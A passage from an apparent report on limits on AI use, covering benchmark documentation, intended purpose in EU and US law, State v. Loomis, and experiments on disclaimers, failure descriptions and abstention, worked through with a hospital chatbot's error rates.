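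The researchers graded 20 reports on leading AI systems, published from 2023 to 2025, for how fully they gave this information. The scale ran from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations, at 1.30, but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The grades measure only disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work could get full marks for review.

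*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) links published scores to information about the benchmark used, including its purpose, limitations and unsupported uses. A manager who looks up a model's exam score could see on the same site that the exam's makers never meant it to support decisions about patients. The system covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Most benchmarks have little documentation. Only 211 of the 635 have a benchmark card, a form similar to the one Raman and colleagues propose. The median benchmark has three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%). The contrast between benchmarks with and without a card is clearest among those used to test GPT-5, where documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest.

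Even a complete card should be read with care, because a language model writes it from the benchmark's paper and website. Software checks the text against those sources for accuracy but doesn't check for omissions. If the benchmark's makers never listed unsupported uses, the card may have an empty field or the model's guess. The plain-language notes for regulators and other non-specialists explain what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for, but they have no separate line for unsupported uses, which these readers are the most likely to need.

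### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

A statement of intended use helps determine who has which legal duties. The EU's AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider (usually the company that sells the system) specifies. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales material. If a vendor's manual limits a chatbot to booking appointments but its advertisements promise a digital doctor, both help define the chatbot's intended purpose.

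The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). For example, a patient might ask an appointment chatbot about chest pain. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use.

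The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have their own deadline.

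A customer can take on a provider's duties by changing an AI system's purpose. CEE Legal Matters, a legal magazine, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for screening job applications and an employee uses it for this anyway. The employer may then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A hospital that used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, which Annex III also lists, could become a provider in the same way.

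### Intended use in US medical-device law

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, although Congress has exempted some kinds. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intended use by the maker's "objective intent". Under the version of 21 CFR 801.4 that took effect in September 2021, evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

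A maker's knowledge of how people use its product can also be evidence of the use the maker intends. But if the FDA has already authorised a device for one use, the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it for another is not enough by itself to show that the maker intends that other use.

The American limit mainly binds the maker. A doctor may generally use an authorised device for an unlisted purpose, but the maker may not promote that purpose. The AI Act puts more of the burden on the customer, since organisations that use high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions. Under either set of rules, a hospital needs its own restriction, because the maker writes one statement for every buyer and can't name that hospital's leaflets or duty nurse in it.

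### Disclaiming a use that everyone knows about

Both laws work best for products with one main purpose. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost anything, and its maker can disclaim a use while knowing that millions of people rely on it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

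A disclaimer like this gives users little help in deciding what to ask. A patient who asks a chatbot "Can it wait till Monday?" isn't asking for a diagnosis or a treatment, but that may be the most dangerous question a patient can ask it.

Regulators can sometimes disregard a disclaimer. The law firm Freshfields interprets the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that providers can't keep a system out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service. Another firm, ADVANT Nctm, adds that classification depends partly on how the provider presents the system on the market. The provider would have to exclude the use consistently, including in its advertising.

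A maker that consistently excludes a use may escape the AI Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse. That duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the exclusion may keep a chatbot out of that category, however common the excluded use is. The US rule appears more flexible. Its exception protects makers of authorised devices that health professionals use in ways the authorisation doesn't cover, so by its wording it doesn't protect the maker of an unauthorised chatbot that patients use. The FDA could therefore count the maker's knowledge of the excluded use against its disclaimer, though the rule doesn't require it to.

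Makers can write better limits, even though they don't control what people type and blocking every health question would deprive people of many good answers. A company that knows people ask its chatbot about chest pain could state what the chatbot does with such questions, publish how often it does so correctly, and name the cases in which people should not rely on the answer.

### State v. Loomis

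An American court case shows how hard it is to limit the use of a score that a decision-maker already has. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from an interview and their criminal record. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The report cautioned that the scores were for planning treatment and supervision, and should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's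 record under earlier supervision. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated the right to due process. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether the score was accurate. The score came from data about groups, whereas a defendant has a right to an individual sentence. The score also took gender into account.

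#### What the court decided

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, even without knowing how the program weighted them. Using gender made the predictions more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

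The court took the point about group data more seriously. If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, a judge can't tell from the score whether the person in court is one of the 60. The court accepted that a sentence based mainly on such a score might violate due process. But the judge had other information about Loomis, was free to disagree with the COMPAS score, and said after the sentencing that the sentence would have been the same without it.

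The court then set limits for future cases. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that:

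- the company has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet checked the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating
- its developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

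In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

#### Whether a judge could act on the warnings

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges properly sceptical. The warnings mention criticisms without indicating how strong they are, and judges lack the training and information to work that out. Judges are also under pressure to use risk scores, because policies promote them and people tend to defer to numbers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who sat on the court, wrote separately that its limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

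Suppose a judge reads a warning that the program may overrate minority offenders, and the defendant is Black and has a score of 8 out of 10. The judge could treat the 8 as a 7, treat it as a 4 or ignore it, and the warning gives no reason to prefer any of them. The same warning appears in every report, so it can't help the judge tell a sound score from a doubtful one.

The best defence of the ruling is that the score was only one factor. The judge also knew about the crime, the dropped charges and Loomis's past behaviour under supervision, and could weigh these against the score. Judges without a risk score still have to estimate risk, and their own experience also comes from groups of past defendants. Meehl and later researchers found that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. On this view, a score's basis in group data is a reason to look for facts about the individual,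 but not to discard the score.

That is a reason to let judges see the score, but it doesn't show that the limit works. Nobody can observe whether a factor was determinative. The judge may have sincerely believed that the sentence would have been the same and still been wrong, because people can't easily tell how a number has influenced them. The court's line is also hard to follow. A judge may use the score to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community but not to decide on prison, but a judge who decides that someone can't be supervised safely will usually choose prison.

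The duty to explain the other factors is easier to check, since an appeal court can see whether the explanation exists. But a judge can write it after the score has shaped the decision. The court could have required judges to record a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then explain any change. An appeal court could then compare the two sentences instead of relying on the judge's word.

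## Testing whether limits on use work

A limit on use works if people rely less on a system's wrong answers and no less on its right ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 drafts from the hospital's chatbot are sound and 20 are faulty, and nurses send 74 of the sound ones and 16 of the faulty ones as written, or 90 in all. The hospital adds a warning to every draft, and the nurses now send only 70. If those are 66 sound drafts and 4 faulty ones, the warning has mostly worked. If they are 57 sound and 13 faulty, the nurses have become warier of all the drafts and are rewriting many sound ones. The total is 70 in both cases, so the hospital has to measure reliance on sound and faulty drafts separately.

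### A disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) took both measurements for three ways of making people more careful with an AI's advice. They had 400 people, recruited online, answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and showed one at random.

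One group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words where the model's confidence was lowest. The fourth group saw an argument or calculation that implied the answer without stating it.

The researchers counted only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the participant had followed it. These are the results for the logic questions:

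| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but only the disclaimer also increased reliance on right advice. Highlighting and implied answers appeared to reduce reliance on right advice, though those drops could be due to chance.

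Bo and colleagues summarise the two figures as a ratio, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. That was the only statistically significant result among 12 comparisons of the ratio, so it could easily be a fluke, and it comes from just two logic questions. On the jars, no intervention significantly improved the ratio.

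The ratio can also make an intervention look better than it is. In one analysis of the jar task, the researchers counted only people who had adopted the advice almost completely. The disclaimer cut the rate of such reliance from 32% to 21% for bad advice, but also from 47% to 39% for good advice. The ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91 even though people relied on good advice less often. Someone who followed 2% of good advice and 1% of bad advice would have a ratio of 2, higher than any group in the experiment. The hospital should look at both rates.

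A general drop in reliance helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced the use of right advice by 14 percentage points and of wrong advice by 18. If half of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, as in the experiment, people lose 7 right answers and avoid 9 wrong ones. If only 10 are wrong, the same changes mean they lose about 13 right answers and avoid about 2 wrong ones. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but highlighting could then do more harm than good.

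Rejecting wrong advice doesn't give people the right answer. Participants got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right. No intervention significantly changed their final accuracy.

### Warnings that lower trust

A more detailed warning might tell people when to be careful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment with 500 American adults and hypotheses registered in advance. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below a chatbot's replies. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some people got cards on general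 risks and others on risks specific to health. Some also read how language models work and why this leads to errors.

Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear further effect.

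The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 among people given the cards and 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their written comments suggest a reason, since many said they would verify important information but few said what they would check or how.

These results don't show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer. Making people more confident is also a doubtful goal. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards reduced both trust and confidence in people with little knowledge, which may have been an improvement. Bo and colleagues found a similar problem on the logic questions, where people's confidence rose more after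 a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

The effect also depended on what people wanted from a chatbot. After reading the cards, they were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but they still preferred the chatbot for companionship. A hospital can't assume that a warning about medical errors will discourage lonely patients from using its chatbot for companionship.

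In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the research and find that short, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they consider. In a randomised trial they cite, by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study they cite, by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

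Any effect may also fade. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who repeatedly see the same disclaimer may stop noticing it, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to weaken with time, but their participants answered only four questions. A nurse might see the hospital's warning forty times a day. Like the warnings on risk scores after the *Loomis* case, it would be the same whether the draft was sound or faulty.

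### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The hospital could instead give nurses an explanation of each answer or links to sources, so that they have something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared these two options in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones.

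| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match people's own guesses.

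Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources instead raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. But people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Some participants wrote that having links made an answer more credible, or that a lack of links was a warning sign. The links in this study led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant pages might seem just as credible.

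Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained such contradictions. However, the contradictions occurred naturally and in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubt the answers.

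When the chatbot drafts a reply about preparing for a scan, the hospital could show the relevant passage from its leaflet beside the draft. A nurse can compare the two in seconds without opening a link. The chatbot's explanation of why its reply is right would be less useful, because it might persuade her just as well when the reply is wrong.

### Telling people where a system fails

A more specific warning might read, "This chatbot is often wrong about which medicines to stop before a scan." *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people. The tasks were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone and 25 worked with an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. Another 25 worked with the same AI and were told the same figure, but also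 saw its accuracy on certain types of item where it did much worse. Items of those types made up 10 of the 30.

The descriptions improved people's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with a description, and they relied on the AI more on the other items, where it was usually right. The benefit varied because a description adds little if people can already see that the AI is wrong, and it doesn't help them correct the mistake if they can't identify the bird themselves.

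The descriptions improved decisions but had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. Zhou and colleagues found that the cards lowered trust, but they did not measure decisions. A hospital that judged its warnings by a survey of trust would therefore have rejected the descriptions and might have adopted the cards.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do. To choose which failures to describe, the hospital could use two measures from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*:

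coverage = errors on one type of case ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors on that type ÷ right answers on that type

Suppose the chatbot made 60 errors last month, and 24 of them were among its 64 replies about medicines. Messages about medicines then have a coverage of 40% (24 of the 60 errors) and an error ratio of 0.6 (24 errors to 40 good replies), so they deserve a warning. A warning for "complicated messages" might cover even more of the errors but appear on so many good replies that nurses would learn to ignore it.

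Stringham and colleagues investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people where GPT-3.5 fails had not improved their answers to exam questions. They checked whether this could be because the model's errors followed no pattern, by looking for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5's errors did follow patterns, and five such types accounted for 37.6% of them. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. If this holds more widely, there will be fewer simple warnings to give about better models.

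Another possible cause was that automatic methods often missed such patterns. A third was the way researchers had measured success. In Stringham and colleagues' own experiment, teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but did not make them more accurate when working with it. Someone can know that an answer is unreliable and still need another person's help to give a better one.

### Choosing in advance where a model may act

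People can also use what they know about a model's failures to limit in advance the kinds of case it may act on. This is called conditional delegation. The hospital's rule that the chatbot may draft replies about preparing for scans is an example.

Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this approach on abusive online comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). They asked 240 people, who were not recruited for experience as moderators, to write at least ten keyword rules each. Most participants could see a model's judgements of sample comments, and under their rules the system reported a comment only if it contained the keyword and the model also judged it abusive. A comparison group worked without the model, and under their rules the system reported every comment that contained the keyword.

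A rule based only on the word "you" would report a huge number of harmless comments. Combining the word with the model made a good rule for Wikipedia comments, because the model could often distinguish insults from ordinary remarks.

The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that were really abusive. The rules that people wrote for the model were more precise than the model acting alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those it had learned from and on less familiar comments from Reddit. They were also more precise than the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there, and rules that keep a model away from its worst cases can't make it more accurate on the rest.

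Extra information about the model did not help people write more precise rules. One group saw a list of the words that most influenced the model's judgements. On Reddit, this group's combined rules were less precise than those written without extra information, apparently because people adopted common words from the list without checking how well those words worked.

Comments that matched none of the rules got no further attention. This may be acceptable on a forum with more abuse than its volunteers can handle, but a hospital can't ignore every message its chatbot isn't allowed to answer.

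### Detecting cases outside the scope

An enforced limit automates part of the decision that a warning leaves to the user. Software first checks whether a case is within the permitted scope. If it isn't, the AI abstains, meaning it gives no answer, and the case is handed over to a person.

Cases outside a limit are hardest to detect when they resemble permitted ones. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* tested three detectors with medical models, including one that classifies skin lesions from photographs. The detectors compare a new input with the data the model learned from and reject it if it differs too much. The researchers set the detectors to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which meant wrongly rejecting about one in 20.

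The skin model needed a detector because it classified every photograph of a face as a blood-vessel lesion. The two better detectors caught at least 95% of the faces and of everyday photographs such as cars and cats, but only 10% and 26% of skin images from another collection. The model's accuracy was 92% on familiar images and 74% on these, so the detectors let through most of the images on which the model was less reliable but still gave plausible answers.

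A hospital's detector would probably handle a request for a cake recipe easily. "Do I take my metformin before the scan?" is harder, because it looks like a permitted question about scans. If the hospital tests the detector mainly on recipes and parking complaints, it will get an excellent result but learn little about how the detector handles harder messages like this one. It should collect messages that nurses found deceptively ordinary and report the detector's success on those separately.

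Familiar cases can also be worth handing to a person. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) describe a router, a program that sends each case to the AI or a person, depending on which is likely to handle it better. They train the router and the AI together, so the AI specialises in cases that people find hard. The router can also account for different people's strengths, so a hospital might use it to send questions about medicines to a pharmacist. A further check sends unfamiliar cases to people, on the assumption that people adapt better than the AI.

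In tests with real people's responses and partly artificial data, this arrangement did better than either people or the AI alone. Building one for a hospital would be difficult because hospital records show only what happened after the advice staff gave. If a nurse told a patient to wait and the patient recovered, nobody knows what would have happened if the nurse had called the patient in.

### When a handover reduces errors

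The hospital can use a few error rates to estimate whether a handover will help. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 messages without a nurse checking its replies. It gets 5% of the 800 in-scope messages wrong and 40% of the 200 out-of-scope messages wrong, for a total of 40 + 80 = 120 errors.

The hospital then installs a detector that hands over 150 of the 200 out-of-scope messages. It also hands over 80 in-scope messages by mistake. If the chatbot's error rates stay the same on the messages it keeps, the results are:

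| | Messages | Errors without handover | Handed over | Kept by the chatbot | Errors on kept messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 800 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 36 |
| Out of scope | 200 | 80 | 150 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 230 | 770 | 56 |

The nurses now answer 230 messages. If they get 10% wrong, they make 23 errors, and the total falls from 120 to 56 + 23 = 79.

The benefit depends on how good the nurses are. If *e* is their error rate, then:

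total errors = 56 + 230*e*

This equals the original 120 when *e* is 64 ÷ 230, or about 28%. Above that rate, the handover does more harm than good. A nurse who has the patient's record open and has learned from the outcomes of similar cases may do far better, but the hospital should measure the rate rather than assume it.

Even in the successful version, some handovers add errors. Of the 80 in-scope messages handed over, the nurses get 8 wrong, while the chatbot would have got 4 wrong. All the benefit comes from the 150 out-of-scope messages handed over, where errors fall from 60 to 15. A perfect detector would hand over all 200 out-of-scope messages and no others, leaving 60 errors, 40 by the chatbot and 20 by the nurses.

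The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an out-of-scope error does five times as much harm as an in-scope one, because more out-of-scope messages are about symptoms, the harm falls from 440 units to 219. The handover would then be worthwhile as long as the nurses' error rate stayed below about 37%.

### Missed cases and the experts' workload

The detector in this example misses 50 out-of-scope messages, which make up only 6% of the messages the chatbot keeps but produce 20 of its 56 errors. A detector like the better of the two detectors on unfamiliar skin images would do much worse. If it handed over 50 of the 200 out-of-scope messages and 40 of the 800 in-scope ones, errors would fall only from 120 to 107.

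Missed cases could also become more dangerous once staff know that a detector is running. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on an AI for items without a description of its failures, which helped because the AI was usually right on those items. But nurses checking the chatbot's drafts may assume that a draft without an alert is safe, even when the detector has missed a problem. No experiment has tested this with patients' messages, but the risk is a reason to keep checking drafts that raise no alert.

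The hospital might respond to missed cases by making the detector stricter. Suppose it now sends the nurses 180 of the out-of-scope messages, but also 240 of the in-scope ones. The chatbot makes 36 errors on the messages it keeps, and the nurses make 42 on the 420 they receive. The total of 78 is only one fewer than before, but the nurses have 190 more messages to answer, which takes almost 16 extra hours at five minutes each. If rushing raised their error rate from 10% to 12%, the total would rise to about 86.

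Too many false alarms can also make staff abandon a system. Lai and colleagues used a version of their model to report abusive comments on a real Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones. This is only one case, and the model was working alone, without rules about where it could act.

### People with no expert to turn to

Abstention can leave people worse off if nobody takes over the declined cases. If the hospital's chatbot declines a message at night and no nurse is on duty, the patient may search the internet, ask a friend or do nothing. The calculation should then use the error rate of whatever the patient does instead. If patients choose wrongly on half of the 230 declined messages, the total is 56 + 115 = 171 errors, compared with 120 with no limit.

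An error rate of about half is plausible, since people using their ordinary sources did at least that badly in Bean and colleagues' trial. But people using chatbots did no better, so refusing to answer may harm patients less than the chatbot's error rate on its own suggests. The hospital needs to know what patients do after a refusal and what they would have done after an answer.

Some groups of patients may also be refused more often than others. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* gives the example of a skin model trained only on pale skin, whose detector might reject a good photograph from someone with darker skin. The rejection would be correct, since the model can't be trusted with the image, but the patient would still get no help. The hospital should compare refusal rates between groups of patients, such as those who write in a second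 language, and make sure that the groups refused most often can reach a person quickly.

The chatbot could give a partial answer instead of a full one or none. For a message about chest symptoms, it could say that it can't judge whether waiting is safe, list the signs that require an ambulance and give the number of a night service. The hospital would have to test this answer too, to see whether patients understand it and act on it.

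### From laboratory tasks to real use

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, usually short online experiments with paid volunteers. Bo and colleagues' participants knew they were in an experiment, had already worked out their own answers, and could not ask the AI follow-up questions. Zhou and colleagues' participants read prepared conversations. The detectors ran on stored data, and the people who saw their confidence scores made only hypothetical medical decisions.

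Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of how people respond to errors by an organisation's chatbot. Bo and colleagues cite one classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong advice. Court records also provide some evidence from real use, and by May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. Blanchard and colleagues take such cases as a sign that awareness and warnings may not be enough when checking is optional. But the database can't show how well warnings work, because it doesn't count the lawyers who noticed an invented citation and removed it.

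Organisations can't count on a warning to protect them legally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

The hospital can collect its own evidence before it enforces a limit. For a month, the detector would run on real messages without acting on them, while nurses handled every message as usual. Without seeing the detector's result, the nurses would record whether each message was in scope and whether the chatbot's draft was sound. If 200 messages were out of scope and the detector flagged 150 of them, its true catch rate would probably be between 69% and 80%. A doctor would review a sample of the nurses' own replies to estimate their error rate.

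With these figures, the hospital can repeat the handover calculation using real numbers, but it can't tell how the nurses will behave once the detector is acting. To find out, it could switch the detector on for half the nurses, chosen at random, and have a doctor review a sample of the drafts that raised no alert before they go out. If the nurses with the detector approve more of the faulty drafts than their colleagues do, the detector is giving them false reassurance, and the hospital would have to subtract these extra errors from the ones the handover prevents.
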